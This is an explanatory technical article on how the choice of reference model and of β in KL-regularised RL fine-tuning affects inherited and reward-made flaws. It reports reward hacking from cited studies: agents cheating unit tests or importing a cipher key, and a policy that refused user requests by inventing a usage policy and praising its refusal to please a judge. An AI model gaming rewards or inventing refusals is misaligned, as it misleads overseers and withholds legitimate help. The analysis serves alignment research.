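# Choosing a cleaner reference model for KL-regularised fine-tuning

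## What the reference model does in fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text, mostly from the web, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the base model on example answers so that it responds to instructions instead of just continuing the text. The last stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, the responses are scored, and training raises the probability of those that score well.

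In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict people's judgements from their comparisons of responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from a program that, for instance, runs unit tests on code or compares a final answer with the known one. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt.

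Many recipes also add a penalty for moving away from a frozen model, called the reference model or anchor. This is usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. If that copy sometimes produces unwanted output, the penalty makes the output harder to remove. A developer can use a cleaner model as the reference instead, but whether that helps depends on how the penalty works and what other purposes the original checkpoint served.

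### The penalty and the training objective

The cost is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy π, a reference model π_ref and a prompt x, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. In words: for each response, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes it than the reference does, then average these numbers using the policy's own probabilities. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is also lopsided. As Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, explains, this direction of the divergence becomes large when the policy puts substantial probability where the reference puts little.

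Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one acceptable and one unwanted, and the reference model gives the unwanted one a probability of 10%. A policy that also produces it 10% of the time has a KL divergence of zero. If the reference gave it a probability of 0.1% instead, the same policy would have a divergence of about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). The KL term would then penalise behaviour that it did not penalise before, even though the policy and the reward are unchanged.

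Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so training software estimates the divergence from samples. The policy generates a response, both models compute the probability of each token in it, and the difference in log-probabilities is the estimate. The reference therefore has to stay in memory alongside the policy and process everything the policy generates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model scores the response once, at the end, while the penalty is spread over the tokens.

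Training then maximises expected reward minus the penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

Here r is the reward and β (beta) sets how heavily drift from the reference is penalised relative to reward. A large β keeps the policy near the reference, and a small one lets it move further for the same gain in reward. The exact maximiser is the reference distribution with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, so two responses with equal reward keep the same relative probabilities they had under the reference.

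*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the formula to optimal control theory and credits Ziegler and colleagues with bringing it to language-model fine-tuning in 2019. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, that early work set a target for the KL divergence and let a controller raise or lower β to hit it. Later practice moved to a small constant β, such as the 0.05 in the open-source training library open-instruct. Implementations also differ in where they put the KL term. Classic RLHF subtracts it from the reward, whereas GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each response against others for the same prompt, adds it directly to the training loss, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In both cases the reference model enters the calculation through the same log-probabilities.

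### Why anyone pays it

The oldest reason for the KL penalty is that reward models score some responses wrongly. A reward model learns from a limited sample of responses, and a policy that optimises its score hard enough will find responses unlike any in that sample that score well without deserving to. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the penalty as keeping the policy near the region where the reward model was trained and where the language is known to be reasonable.

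Without the KL penalty, fine-tuning can make a model's text incoherent. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) cites experiments from 2019 and 2020 in which language models trained without the penalty often learned to output nonsense. Lambert lists milder failures: repeated text, sudden switches of language, excessive special characters, and fluent mathematical reasoning that reaches a wildly wrong answer.

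A policy trained on one task can also forget skills that the training doesn't cover. Lambert reports a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that this forgetting correlates with the KL divergence between the trained policy and the model it started from (R² = 0.96), even though they measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task. Because the correlation is with drift from the starting model, it supports the KL penalty most directly when the reference is a copy of that model.

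A small penalty can also keep the policy's responses varied. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a recipe for training models to write database queries, compared two runs of the same Gemma model. With β at zero, the policy's entropy (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are) fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within the first 40 steps, and accuracy later stalled. In the other run, β was 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and then zero. Entropy fell more slowly, and accuracy kept rising well past the point where the first run levelled off.

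The penalty does not guarantee that training will preserve the base model's ability to produce good responses. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best response. Simple policy-gradient training, with exact gradients and a penalty towards the base model, still makes the probability of a best response exponentially small while average reward rises. A penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is too weak to prevent this drop. The problem is artificial, but any run with a fixed reference involves a trade-off between holding the policy back and letting it improve.

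The penalty is a sum over tokens, so it suppresses gibberish well but is much less effective against a bad plan written in ordinary prose. Each sentence of a fluent, well-organised cheat may be quite likely under the reference model, given the sentences before it.

### Three roles, usually one checkpoint

The reference checkpoint is usually used in two other ways. The policy starts training from its weights, and in RLHF it often also generates the responses that people compare to produce the reward model's training data. In the standard procedure Casper and colleagues describe, developers sample responses from the initial model, collect feedback on them, fit the reward model to that feedback, and then train the same initial model against the reward model.

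By convention, the same model usually fills these roles. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the reference as "usually a frozen copy of the starting model", and Lambert writes that it is most often the instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The objective requires only a model that can assign probabilities to the policy's tokens.

Replacing the reference changes only the KL penalty. The policy still starts from the old weights, so at the first step it produces the flaw as often as before. When the reference is a copy of the starting policy, the divergence starts at zero and the penalty restrains only later movement. With a different model as reference, the divergence starts above zero, and the penalty pulls the policy towards the new reference's distribution from the outset, on the flaw and on everything else. The reward model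 still reflects what it learned from the old checkpoint's responses and is probably most reliable near that checkpoint, so a distant reference could draw the policy towards responses that the reward model scores less reliably.

Someone who starts from a safety-tuned checkpoint and lets the software copy it as the reference has changed both the starting weights and the reference. If the flaw is rarer after fine-tuning, the cleaner starting weights might account for the whole reduction. Isolating the effect of the reference requires two runs with the same starting model, reward and β but different reference models, and few studies have made this comparison.

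### The worry about the pretrained model

Casper and colleagues raised the concern early. They observe that the base model typically serves as both starting point and KL reference, and that a model pretrained on web text is "a convenient initialization – not a principled one". They cite Korbak and colleagues, who showed that KL-penalised training amounts to Bayesian inference with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Web text contains harmful biases, for example about demographic groups. The base model learns these biases, and according to Casper and colleagues' survey, they can persist through RLHF.

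The passage is a good reason to examine the reference, but weak evidence that the reference is to blame. The survey refers to "initialization", which is the starting model, and treats the starting model and the reference together. In its own example, the flaw reaches the policy through the reward model's training data rather than through either of those roles. Suppose that a confident tone goes along with correct answers in the base model's responses. The reward model then learns that confidence is good, and reinforcement learning strengthens the confident tone. A cleaner reference would at most increase the penalty for drifting towards overconfidence, while the reward would still favour it.

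It helps to sort unwanted behaviour by its source. An inherited flaw is behaviour that the reference already assigns appreciable probability, like the 10% response in the toy case, and swapping the reference affects it directly. A reward-made flaw arises because the reward favours it. Many real flaws are partly inherited and partly reward-made.

Developers have three main ways to get a cleaner anchor:

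- A safety-tuned reference is a model that has already had fine-tuning to refuse or avoid harmful behaviour.
- A filtered reference is a model trained on data from which the developers removed examples of the flaw.
- An unlearned reference is a model altered after training to suppress or remove particular knowledge or behaviour.

### Who still uses the penalty

All of this assumes that β is above zero, which can no longer be safely assumed in 2026. The KL penalty is still standard with learned reward models. Lambert describes it as the most popular form of regularisation and says that most RLHF implementations use it as of 2026. With automatic checkers, practice is mixed and has been moving away from the penalty.

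Several recipes for training reasoning models dropped the KL penalty in 2025. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, MiMo and Skywork-OR1 among the recipes that omit it, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that keep it and still report substantial gains. The Skywork team tested the effect of the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model. With the penalty on, the divergence soon dropped towards zero, meaning the policy stayed very close to the reference, and its score on a mathematics competition levelled off. Larger projects also left the penalty out. *GLM-4.5* (2025) excludes it from the reasoning stage, and *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the omission common practice and reports that it caused neither over-optimisation nor instability.

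That is plausible for a checker, which offers far less to exploit than a reward model does, but it would be rash to assume the result holds for RLHF. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a penalty towards a reference in its objective, but finds that different domains need different strengths and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. Limited memory can also be a reason to drop the term. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, loaded no reference because the policy and reference together did not fit in the memory of its two GPUs.

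Recipes for agents, which take many steps with software tools, have also mostly gone without the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026) removes the term "to accelerate RL improvement", and Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use no reference policy. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal, sets β to 0.0. According to Lambert, its developers had found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Their light check of the finished 9-billion-parameter model found two clear cases of reward hacking. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but instead imported the key from the program's own memory. The check did not compare runs with and without a penalty, so we cannot tell whether a penalty would have helped.

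Lambert sees regularisation coming back with large-scale tool use, but the new methods compare the policy being updated with the copy of it that generates responses during training. This copy is slightly older or implemented differently, and over long sessions its probabilities can diverge from the policy's. The methods discard tokens on which the two disagree too much. The copy changes as training proceeds and has whatever flaws the policy has, so there is no fixed model to clean.

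KL terms have also reappeared in distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces its final mixed stage of reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a student model minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences to more than ten specialist teachers. *GLM-5* also ends by distilling from its own earlier checkpoints, to recover skills lost during training. Here the student is trained to match its teachers, with no separate reward to counteract the KL term, so it can pick up a teacher's flaws even more directly than a fine-tuned model picks up those of its reference.

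Whether a cleaner reference model can help depends first on the value of β in the existing recipe. When β is zero, the reference drops out of the objective, so replacing it has no effect. In a schedule like the one in *ReToolSQL*, the reference directly affects training for 80 steps. The starting model still influences the result in both cases, because reinforcement learning trains on responses the policy already produces and, as the research on forgetting found, tends towards solutions close to where it began. A team that trains with β at zero and sees an old flaw survive has to address it through the starting weights or the reward, or turn the penalty back on.

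## How much reward a cleaner reference is worth

When β is above zero, changing the reference model has the same effect on the ideal end point of training as a particular change to the reward. The size of that reward change is proportional to β and depends on how much rarer the flaw is under the cleaner model.

### From the objective to log-odds

Take one prompt, and suppose that training can set the probability π(y) of each response freely, provided the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device for maximising a quantity under a constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every π(y) is zero:

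$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Only the reward and the log-ratio differ between responses. Solving for π(y) and restoring the prompt x gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would take a sum over every possible response, but it cancels from the ratio of two probabilities. For an unwanted response b and an acceptable response g, the logarithm of that ratio is

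$$\log\frac{\pi^*(b \mid x)}{\pi^*(g \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(g \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,b) - r(x,g)}{\beta}$$

The final log-odds of the flaw are therefore the reference's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. The starting model does not appear in this formula, so two runs with the same reference, reward and β have the same optimum, even if one starts from cleaner weights.

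*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) checked the identity in a small simulation that varied only β and kept the reference fixed. Two outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference favoured the lower-scoring one by 1.9 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). The formula predicts that the policy will switch to the higher-scoring output once β falls below about 0.13, and in the simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

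*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior and separates choosing a target distribution from training a network to approximate it. The reference helps define the target, so better optimisation cannot make up for a bad prior. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on settings such as β.

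### One flaw under two references

Suppose a prompt has one unwanted and one acceptable response. The raw reference gives the unwanted response a probability of 20%, and a clean reference gives it 0.2%. The log-odds of the unwanted response are −1.39 under the raw reference and −6.21 under the clean one, a gap of about 4.8 nats. Multiplying the gap by β converts it into reward, which comes to 0.48 at β = 0.1, 0.048 at β = 0.01, and 0.005 at β = 0.001. GX-Chen and colleagues call β = 0.001 a commonly used value.

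With a checker that awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, 0.48 is about half the difference between failing and passing. With a reward model, the usual way to interpret a reward difference is the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts it into the probability that people prefer one response to the other. A difference of 0.48 corresponds to a preference of 62% to 38%, and 0.005 to an almost even split. Only the ratio of reward to β affects the optimum, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β copied from another recipe is therefore of little use unless the rewards are on a similar scale.

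The final rate of the unwanted response depends on the reward as follows:

| β | Reward of unwanted minus acceptable response | Final rate, raw reference | Final rate, clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | +0.3 | 83% | 4% |
| 0.01 | +0.3 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

If the reward favours the acceptable response by 0.3, training removes most of the flaw even with the raw reference. If it favours the unwanted response by 0.3, the flaw takes over with the raw reference but stays at 4% with the clean one, which is still about twenty times the clean reference's rate before training. At β = 0.01, the same reward difference is worth 30 nats, so the clean reference's advantage of 4.8 nats makes no practical difference. It would still help at that β if the reward favoured the flaw by only 0.03.

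*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same formula to errors that enter the reward model through systematic shifts in the raters' state. An error of Δr multiplies the odds by exp(Δr/β), so at β = 0.1 even an error of 0.3 multiplies them by about 20.

A flaw can also persist when the reward correctly ranks the flawed response below the acceptable one. If the reference produces the flaw 80% of the time and β is 0.1, the acceptable response needs a reward advantage of more than 0.14 to become the more likely of the two. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the general condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* and extend the concern to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The DPO loss falls as the policy's log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one rise relative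 to the reference's, so it can fall while the policy still gives the rejected response more probability.

The exchange between reference and reward is exact. Training towards the clean reference has the same optimum as keeping the raw one and adding this term to the reward:

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{clean}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{raw}}(y \mid x)}$$

In the example with β = 0.1, the term deducts 0.46 from the unwanted response's reward and adds 0.02 to the acceptable one's. It also applies to every other response on which the two models differ, even if the difference is unrelated to the flaw. GX-Chen and colleagues use the exchange in the opposite direction, raising the reward of good but improbable responses by just enough to cancel the reference's preference among good responses.

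The reference and β act together, so the same β can have quite different effects with different references. In Dymetman's example of a pass/fail reward, reaching a 90% pass rate requires a β of 0.23 if the reference passes 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it passes half the time. In the 20%-against-0.2% example, suppose the reward is 1 for the acceptable response and 0 for the unwanted one, and the developer wants a flaw rate of 0.1%. The raw reference then requires a β of about 0.18, while the clean one allows 1.4. A developer could use the cleaner reference to get a lower flaw rate at the old β or to apply a stronger penalty at the old flaw rate.

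### When the reward is indifferent

If two responses earn equal reward, the last term of the identity is zero, and the policy keeps the reference's odds between them at every β above zero, so lowering β does not change them. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference restricted to responses that pass the check. A flawed response that passes keeps the same odds relative to other passing responses as it had in the reference.

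A cleaner reference helps most in this case, which is common with automatic checkers. A unit test gives the same reward to a program that solves the problem and to one that recognises the test and prints the expected output. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) applies the identity to such cheats and shows that, at the optimum, they make up the same share of accepted responses on each prompt as they do under the reference. The share pooled over all prompts can still change, because training raises the pass rate more on some prompts than on others. In the paper's test environment, the pooled share rose by 5.7 percentage points although the share on each prompt stayed the same. A reader who sees only the pooled figure could mistake this rise for a change in the model's tendency to cheat.

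Learned reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.01 changes the odds between them by about 10%, so it has little practical effect. At β = 0.001, the same difference multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which outweighs the whole gap between the two references.

Unwanted behaviour usually covers many possible responses, and the same algebra works for sets of responses. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the KL divergence into one term for the total probability of bad versus good responses and further terms for how probability is spread within each group. If every response in a group earns the same reward, the log-odds identity holds for the group totals. If rewards vary within the unwanted group, higher-reward responses count for more, and when β is small, the highest-reward response with appreciable probability dominates the group's total.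 A cleaner reference will therefore help less than you would expect from the group totals if it makes the flaw rarer overall but leaves one high-reward variant untouched.

### Why another divergence does not remove the bias

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the reference passes on its bias to the trained policy even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. They set β to 1, so the optimum multiplies the reference's preference between two responses by the reward model's and rescales. If people prefer one response 70% to 30% and the reference favours it 80% to 20%, the trained policy favours it 90% to 10%. The policy matches people's preferences only if the reference is indifferent between the two responses. Stopping training early can reduce the distortion, but the optimum remains biased.

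Their argument covers all f-divergences, which measure the distance between two distributions by averaging a convex function of the ratio between their probabilities. KL divergence is one example. For any f-divergence, the optimal probability is still the reference probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. Changing the divergence changes only that factor.

The argument is sound for equal rewards, where the factor is the same for both responses and the odds are exactly the reference's. With unequal rewards, the choice of divergence can matter a great deal. Forward KL averages the log-ratio over the reference's responses instead of the policy's. GX-Chen and colleagues give its optimum as

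$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the running example, with β = 0.1 and the reward favouring the unwanted response by 0.3, forward KL gives final rates of 75% with the raw reference and 67% with the clean one. The standard penalty gave 83% and 4%. Forward KL heavily penalises a policy for abandoning what the reference does often, but puts up little resistance to behaviour that the reference almost never shows.

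Some training software may apply this weaker protection unintentionally. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that the usual way of putting the KL estimate in the loss, as in GRPO, gives a biased gradient and does not optimise the intended objective. For a single-token response, the paper's expression for that gradient equals the gradient of forward KL. A team that relies on a clean reference to limit a flaw created by the reward needs to know which penalty its software applies.

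*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) uses forward KL and related divergences to keep the policy producing the full range of the initial model's solutions, and reports better accuracy on mathematics and database queries. Its experiments kept the initial model as the reference, so they do not test a cleaner one. A penalty that preserves the initial model's rarer solutions would also tend to preserve its flaws.

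Xiao and colleagues instead remove the reference from most of the penalty and reward the policy for spreading its probability. This alone did not produce natural language, so they kept the ordinary KL term for responses to which the reference assigns low probability. The mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on the smaller OPT-1.3B. These runs changed the form of the penalty without changing the reference. They also aimed to represent divided opinion faithfully, whereas someone removing a flaw wants a reference biased against that flaw.

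### Probabilities close to zero

If the reference gives a response a probability of exactly zero, the standard KL penalty is infinite for any policy that can produce that response, and no finite reward can offset it. Xiao and colleagues call the result preference collapse. Language models almost never assign a probability of exactly zero, but a small enough probability has nearly the same effect.

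Each tenfold cut in a rare response's reference probability means it needs another 2.3 nats, or 0.23 of reward at β = 0.1, to compensate. Suppose the correct answer to a prompt earns 1 and everything else earns 0. If the reference gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1%, the optimal KL-regularised policy produces it 96% of the time. If the reference probability is one in a million, that rate falls to 2%. A clean reference suppresses cheats in the same way, but it also holds back good answers if the cleaning made them rare, which is the main way a cleaner reference reduces capability.

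How strongly a cleaner reference suppresses a response depends on β. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.014 is enough to make a response with one-in-a-million probability under the reference as likely as its alternatives. A small β therefore lets the reward restore good responses that an over-cleaned reference made rare, but it also lets a small error in the reward bring the flaw back.

Full-length responses can have extreme log-odds for reasons unrelated to quality. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses and found that the reference usually gave one response almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suggest length as one cause, since each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. Because the log-odds of two particular texts can mislead, a developer should estimate how much reward a cleaner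 reference is worth by sampling many responses from each candidate and comparing how often the flaw occurs.

### How real training departs from the optimum

The identity assumes that every probability can be adjusted freely, but a neural network can represent only some distributions. Dymetman shows that maximising the objective over a restricted family of models means finding the member with the smallest KL divergence to the ideal optimum. That member's relative probabilities for equally rewarded responses may still differ greatly from the reference's. In his three-token example, a small β led the policy to put nearly all its probability on one of nine correct sequences.

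Training also takes finite steps on parameters shared by all prompts. Li and colleagues express the change in one response's log-probability as a sum of contributions from every prompt. If a checker rejects a cheat on one prompt and accepts it on another, the rejection can lower the cheat's probability on both. In their experiments, Li and colleagues found rates both above and below the inherited rate. Even without shared parameters, plain gradient training with no penalty favours whichever of two equally rewarded responses the policy already produces more often. The starting model can therefore affect where a real run ends, even though it does not appear in the identity.

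A policy also takes time to move towards a new reference. In an idealised, continuous version of training, *Rate or Fate?* finds that the KL penalty between the bad and good groups closes the gap between the policy's log-odds and the reference's at a rate proportional to β. Halving the gap therefore takes a hundred times as long at β = 0.001 as at β = 0.1. If a policy starts from the raw weights and trains with the clean reference and a reward that neither favours nor penalises the flaw, it still produces the flaw 2.2% of the time when half the gap has closed, which is eleven times the rate at the optimum.

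## Deciding between a cleaner reference and a stronger reward

A developer who finds unwanted behaviour in a trained policy has to work out whether it came from the reference model or the reward. Sampling from the reference gives part of the answer, and a few short training runs at different values of β give most of the rest. The published experiments that come closest to comparing a cleaner reference with a stronger reward are of limited help, because they changed the starting model, the reward or β, and none changed only the reference.

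### Measuring the flaw in the reference

A developer can estimate how often the reference model shows the flaw by sampling its responses to the training prompts and counting the flawed ones. A count of zero doesn't rule out a low rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p ≈ 3/n. So 300 clean samples are still compatible with a rate of 1%, and a developer needs about 1,500 to rule out a rate above 0.2%.

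Training draws many more samples than a test like this. With 4,000 prompts, eight responses per prompt and five passes through the prompts, the policy generates 160,000 responses. A cheat that appears once in 10,000 responses would turn up about 16 times even if training never made it more common. If the cheat is rewarded, each appearance makes the next one more likely.

Whether sampling finds a flaw also depends on the choice of prompts. A model that shows a flaw half the time on one prompt in a thousand has an average rate of 0.05%, and 300 samples spread over different prompts would miss it about 86% of the time. Models often cheat when they fail to find a real solution, so it makes sense to sample the hardest prompts separately and record a rate for each.

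When a behaviour is too rare to sample, a developer can score known bad responses, perhaps from an earlier policy that learned the flaw. Summing the reference model's token log-probabilities gives the exact log-probability of each text, however unlikely it is. One text's probability understates the rate of the flaw, because the same cheat can be worded in many ways. A more useful measure is the text's log-probability under the raw candidate minus its log-probability under the clean one, since most of the effect of length cancels. Multiplying this difference by β gives the reward that the swap would take away from that response.

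With code, the comparison can be narrower still: how likely each reference model makes a line that overwrites the test, relative to a line that attempts the problem, given the same preceding text. If known cheats are at least as likely under the clean candidate as under the raw one, swapping it in will not help against them, even if its sampled responses look safe.

### Training at several values of beta

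The next step is to repeat the training run at three or four values of β, keeping the starting model, reference, reward and number of steps the same. At the ideal end point, the log-odds of the flaw equal the reference's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. For a reference that produces the flaw 20% of the time, that gives these final rates:

| Reward of unwanted minus acceptable response | β = 0.03 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 1 |
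|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.001% | 1.2% | 8% | 16% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| +0.3 | 99.98% | 83% | 40% | 25% |

In every row, the flaw's rate approaches 20% as β grows. A flaw that becomes more common as β grows is probably inherited from the reference, since the reward makes it rarer and the penalty brings it back, while one that becomes less common probably comes from the reward. If the rate stays at the reference's level for every β, the reward scores the two responses equally.

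The final log-odds of the flaw should form a straight line when plotted against 1/β. The slope gives a rough estimate of the reward difference, and the intercept gives a rough estimate of the reference's log-odds. For example, rates of 83% at β = 0.1 and 40% at β = 0.3 give a slope of 0.3 and an intercept of −1.39, which corresponds to a reference rate of 20%. If sampling the reference gives a very different rate, the runs have probably not converged, or the flaw is much more common on some prompts than on others. The slope is harder to interpret with GRPO, which usually divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses.

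The remedy depends on the pattern:

- If the flaw grows with β, try a lower β first, because it costs nothing. A cleaner reference is worth the trouble when the lower β causes other problems, such as incoherent text or reward hacking elsewhere.
- If the rate is flat at the reference's level, lowering β won't help. The developer needs a cleaner reference or a reward that tells the two responses apart.
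- If the flaw shrinks as β grows, the reward needs fixing. A cleaner reference can fully offset the reward only if it lowers the log-odds of the flaw by at least the reward difference divided by β.

Pass/fail checkers make it harder to tell whether cheating comes from the reference or the reward. Suppose the reference solves a problem 10% of the time, cheats 5% of the time and otherwise fails, and the checker accepts both solutions and cheats. The optimal policy then cheats 11% of the time at β = 1 and 33% of the time as β approaches zero. The reward raises the cheating rate because cheating gets a higher reward than failing. But cheating and solving get the same reward, so cheats make up a third of accepted responses at every β, just as they do in the reference. A developer should therefore plot, for each prompt, the share of accepted responses that are cheats, as well as the overall cheating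 rate.

A large β also slows learning in general, so a policy that rarely cheats may simply have learned little. Measuring real task performance alongside the flaw helps show whether this has happened. A run at β = 0 is also useful, because a flaw that persists there does not depend on the reference.

All of this relies on the formula for the ideal end point. Two of the studies below varied β, but neither set out to test the sweep as a diagnostic, so its result is a strong hint rather than proof.

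### Hacking that the penalty did not stop

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran such a sweep with a learned reward. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and had it score responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then used those judges as the reward for training policies. Scoring the finished policies with the large model showed whether a policy had improved or had only learned to get high scores from its own judge.

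Judges that gave a score without writing out reasoning led to severe reward hacking. The training judge's scores for the policies approached the maximum while the gold-standard judge's scores fell. A larger training judge did not prevent this, but it generally delayed the fall and allowed the gold-standard scores to peak higher.

Liu and colleagues then used the largest of these judges, built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with β at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Every run started from the original Llama model and used it as the reference, so only β changed. Hacking was similar at every value. They note that this agrees with a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty brought no measurable gain under their gold-standard reward.

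A flat result like this probably means that even the largest β was too small. If the reward had neither favoured nor penalised hacking, the hacking rate would have stayed at the reference's level, and it did not. When GRPO rescales each group of rewards to a standard deviation of one, an advantage of one standard deviation corresponds to 10 nats at β = 0.1. A cleaner reference would have to make the hack about 22,000 times rarer to cancel that advantage. The sweep probably covered only the left-hand side of the bottom row in the table above.

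A stronger reward did not solve the problem either. Policies trained with judges that had learned to reproduce the large model's written reasoning scored very well when the large model itself judged them. The Llama policy did so by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding a note praising the refusal. Liu and colleagues found this in all of the more than 100 responses they inspected. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1. With that model as judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, ahead of several much larger models.

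It was also hard to tell in advance which reward was stronger. On a fixed test set, a 14-billion-parameter judge with written scoring guidelines but no reasoning scored 89.7 for agreement with the gold-standard judge (where 100 is perfect agreement), and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. But the gold-standard judge's scores fell for policies trained with the guideline-based judge and rose for those trained with the reasoning judge. A developer comparing two rewards therefore has to train a policy against each one and examine what each policy writes.

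### When reward errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely for some kinds of reward error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of real quality and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. They prove that when errors make the reward heavy-tailed over the reference model's responses, there are policies with arbitrarily high reward, arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference, and no more real quality than the reference.

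The policy in the proof behaves almost exactly like the reference but moves a small probability p onto responses with enormous errors. If the reference gives those responses a total probability of q, the KL divergence is roughly p log(p/q). Suppose the chance of an error larger than t under the reference is 1/t³. Producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses raises average reward by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.15 nats. Producing errors above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 responses also raises it by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. For the same gain, the divergence approaches zero as the errors get larger.

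A cleaner reference barely changes this result. If cleaning made the extreme responses a hundred times rarer, the divergence would rise by p log 100, which is 0.046 nats in the 1% case and 0.00005 nats in the other.

The result depends on the error being heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that real quality grows without limit as β falls if error and quality are independent, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound. A bounded reward, such as a pass/fail check or a judge's score from 0 to 9, also prevents the catastrophic case. The hacking that Liu and colleagues saw must therefore have another cause. One possible cause is that errors and quality are not independent, so the responses a judge overrates most are also bad ones. Kwa and colleagues suggest this explanation for Gao and colleagues' earlier results.

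Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy-tailed rewards in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random token sequences and chat-model responses, and ran an adversarial search for high-scoring text on the larger model. Most of the evidence pointed to light tails. Using the best text from the search in 1% of responses would increase KL divergence from the reference model by about 13 nats and raise average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it doesn't rule out others that would raise reward more for the same divergence.

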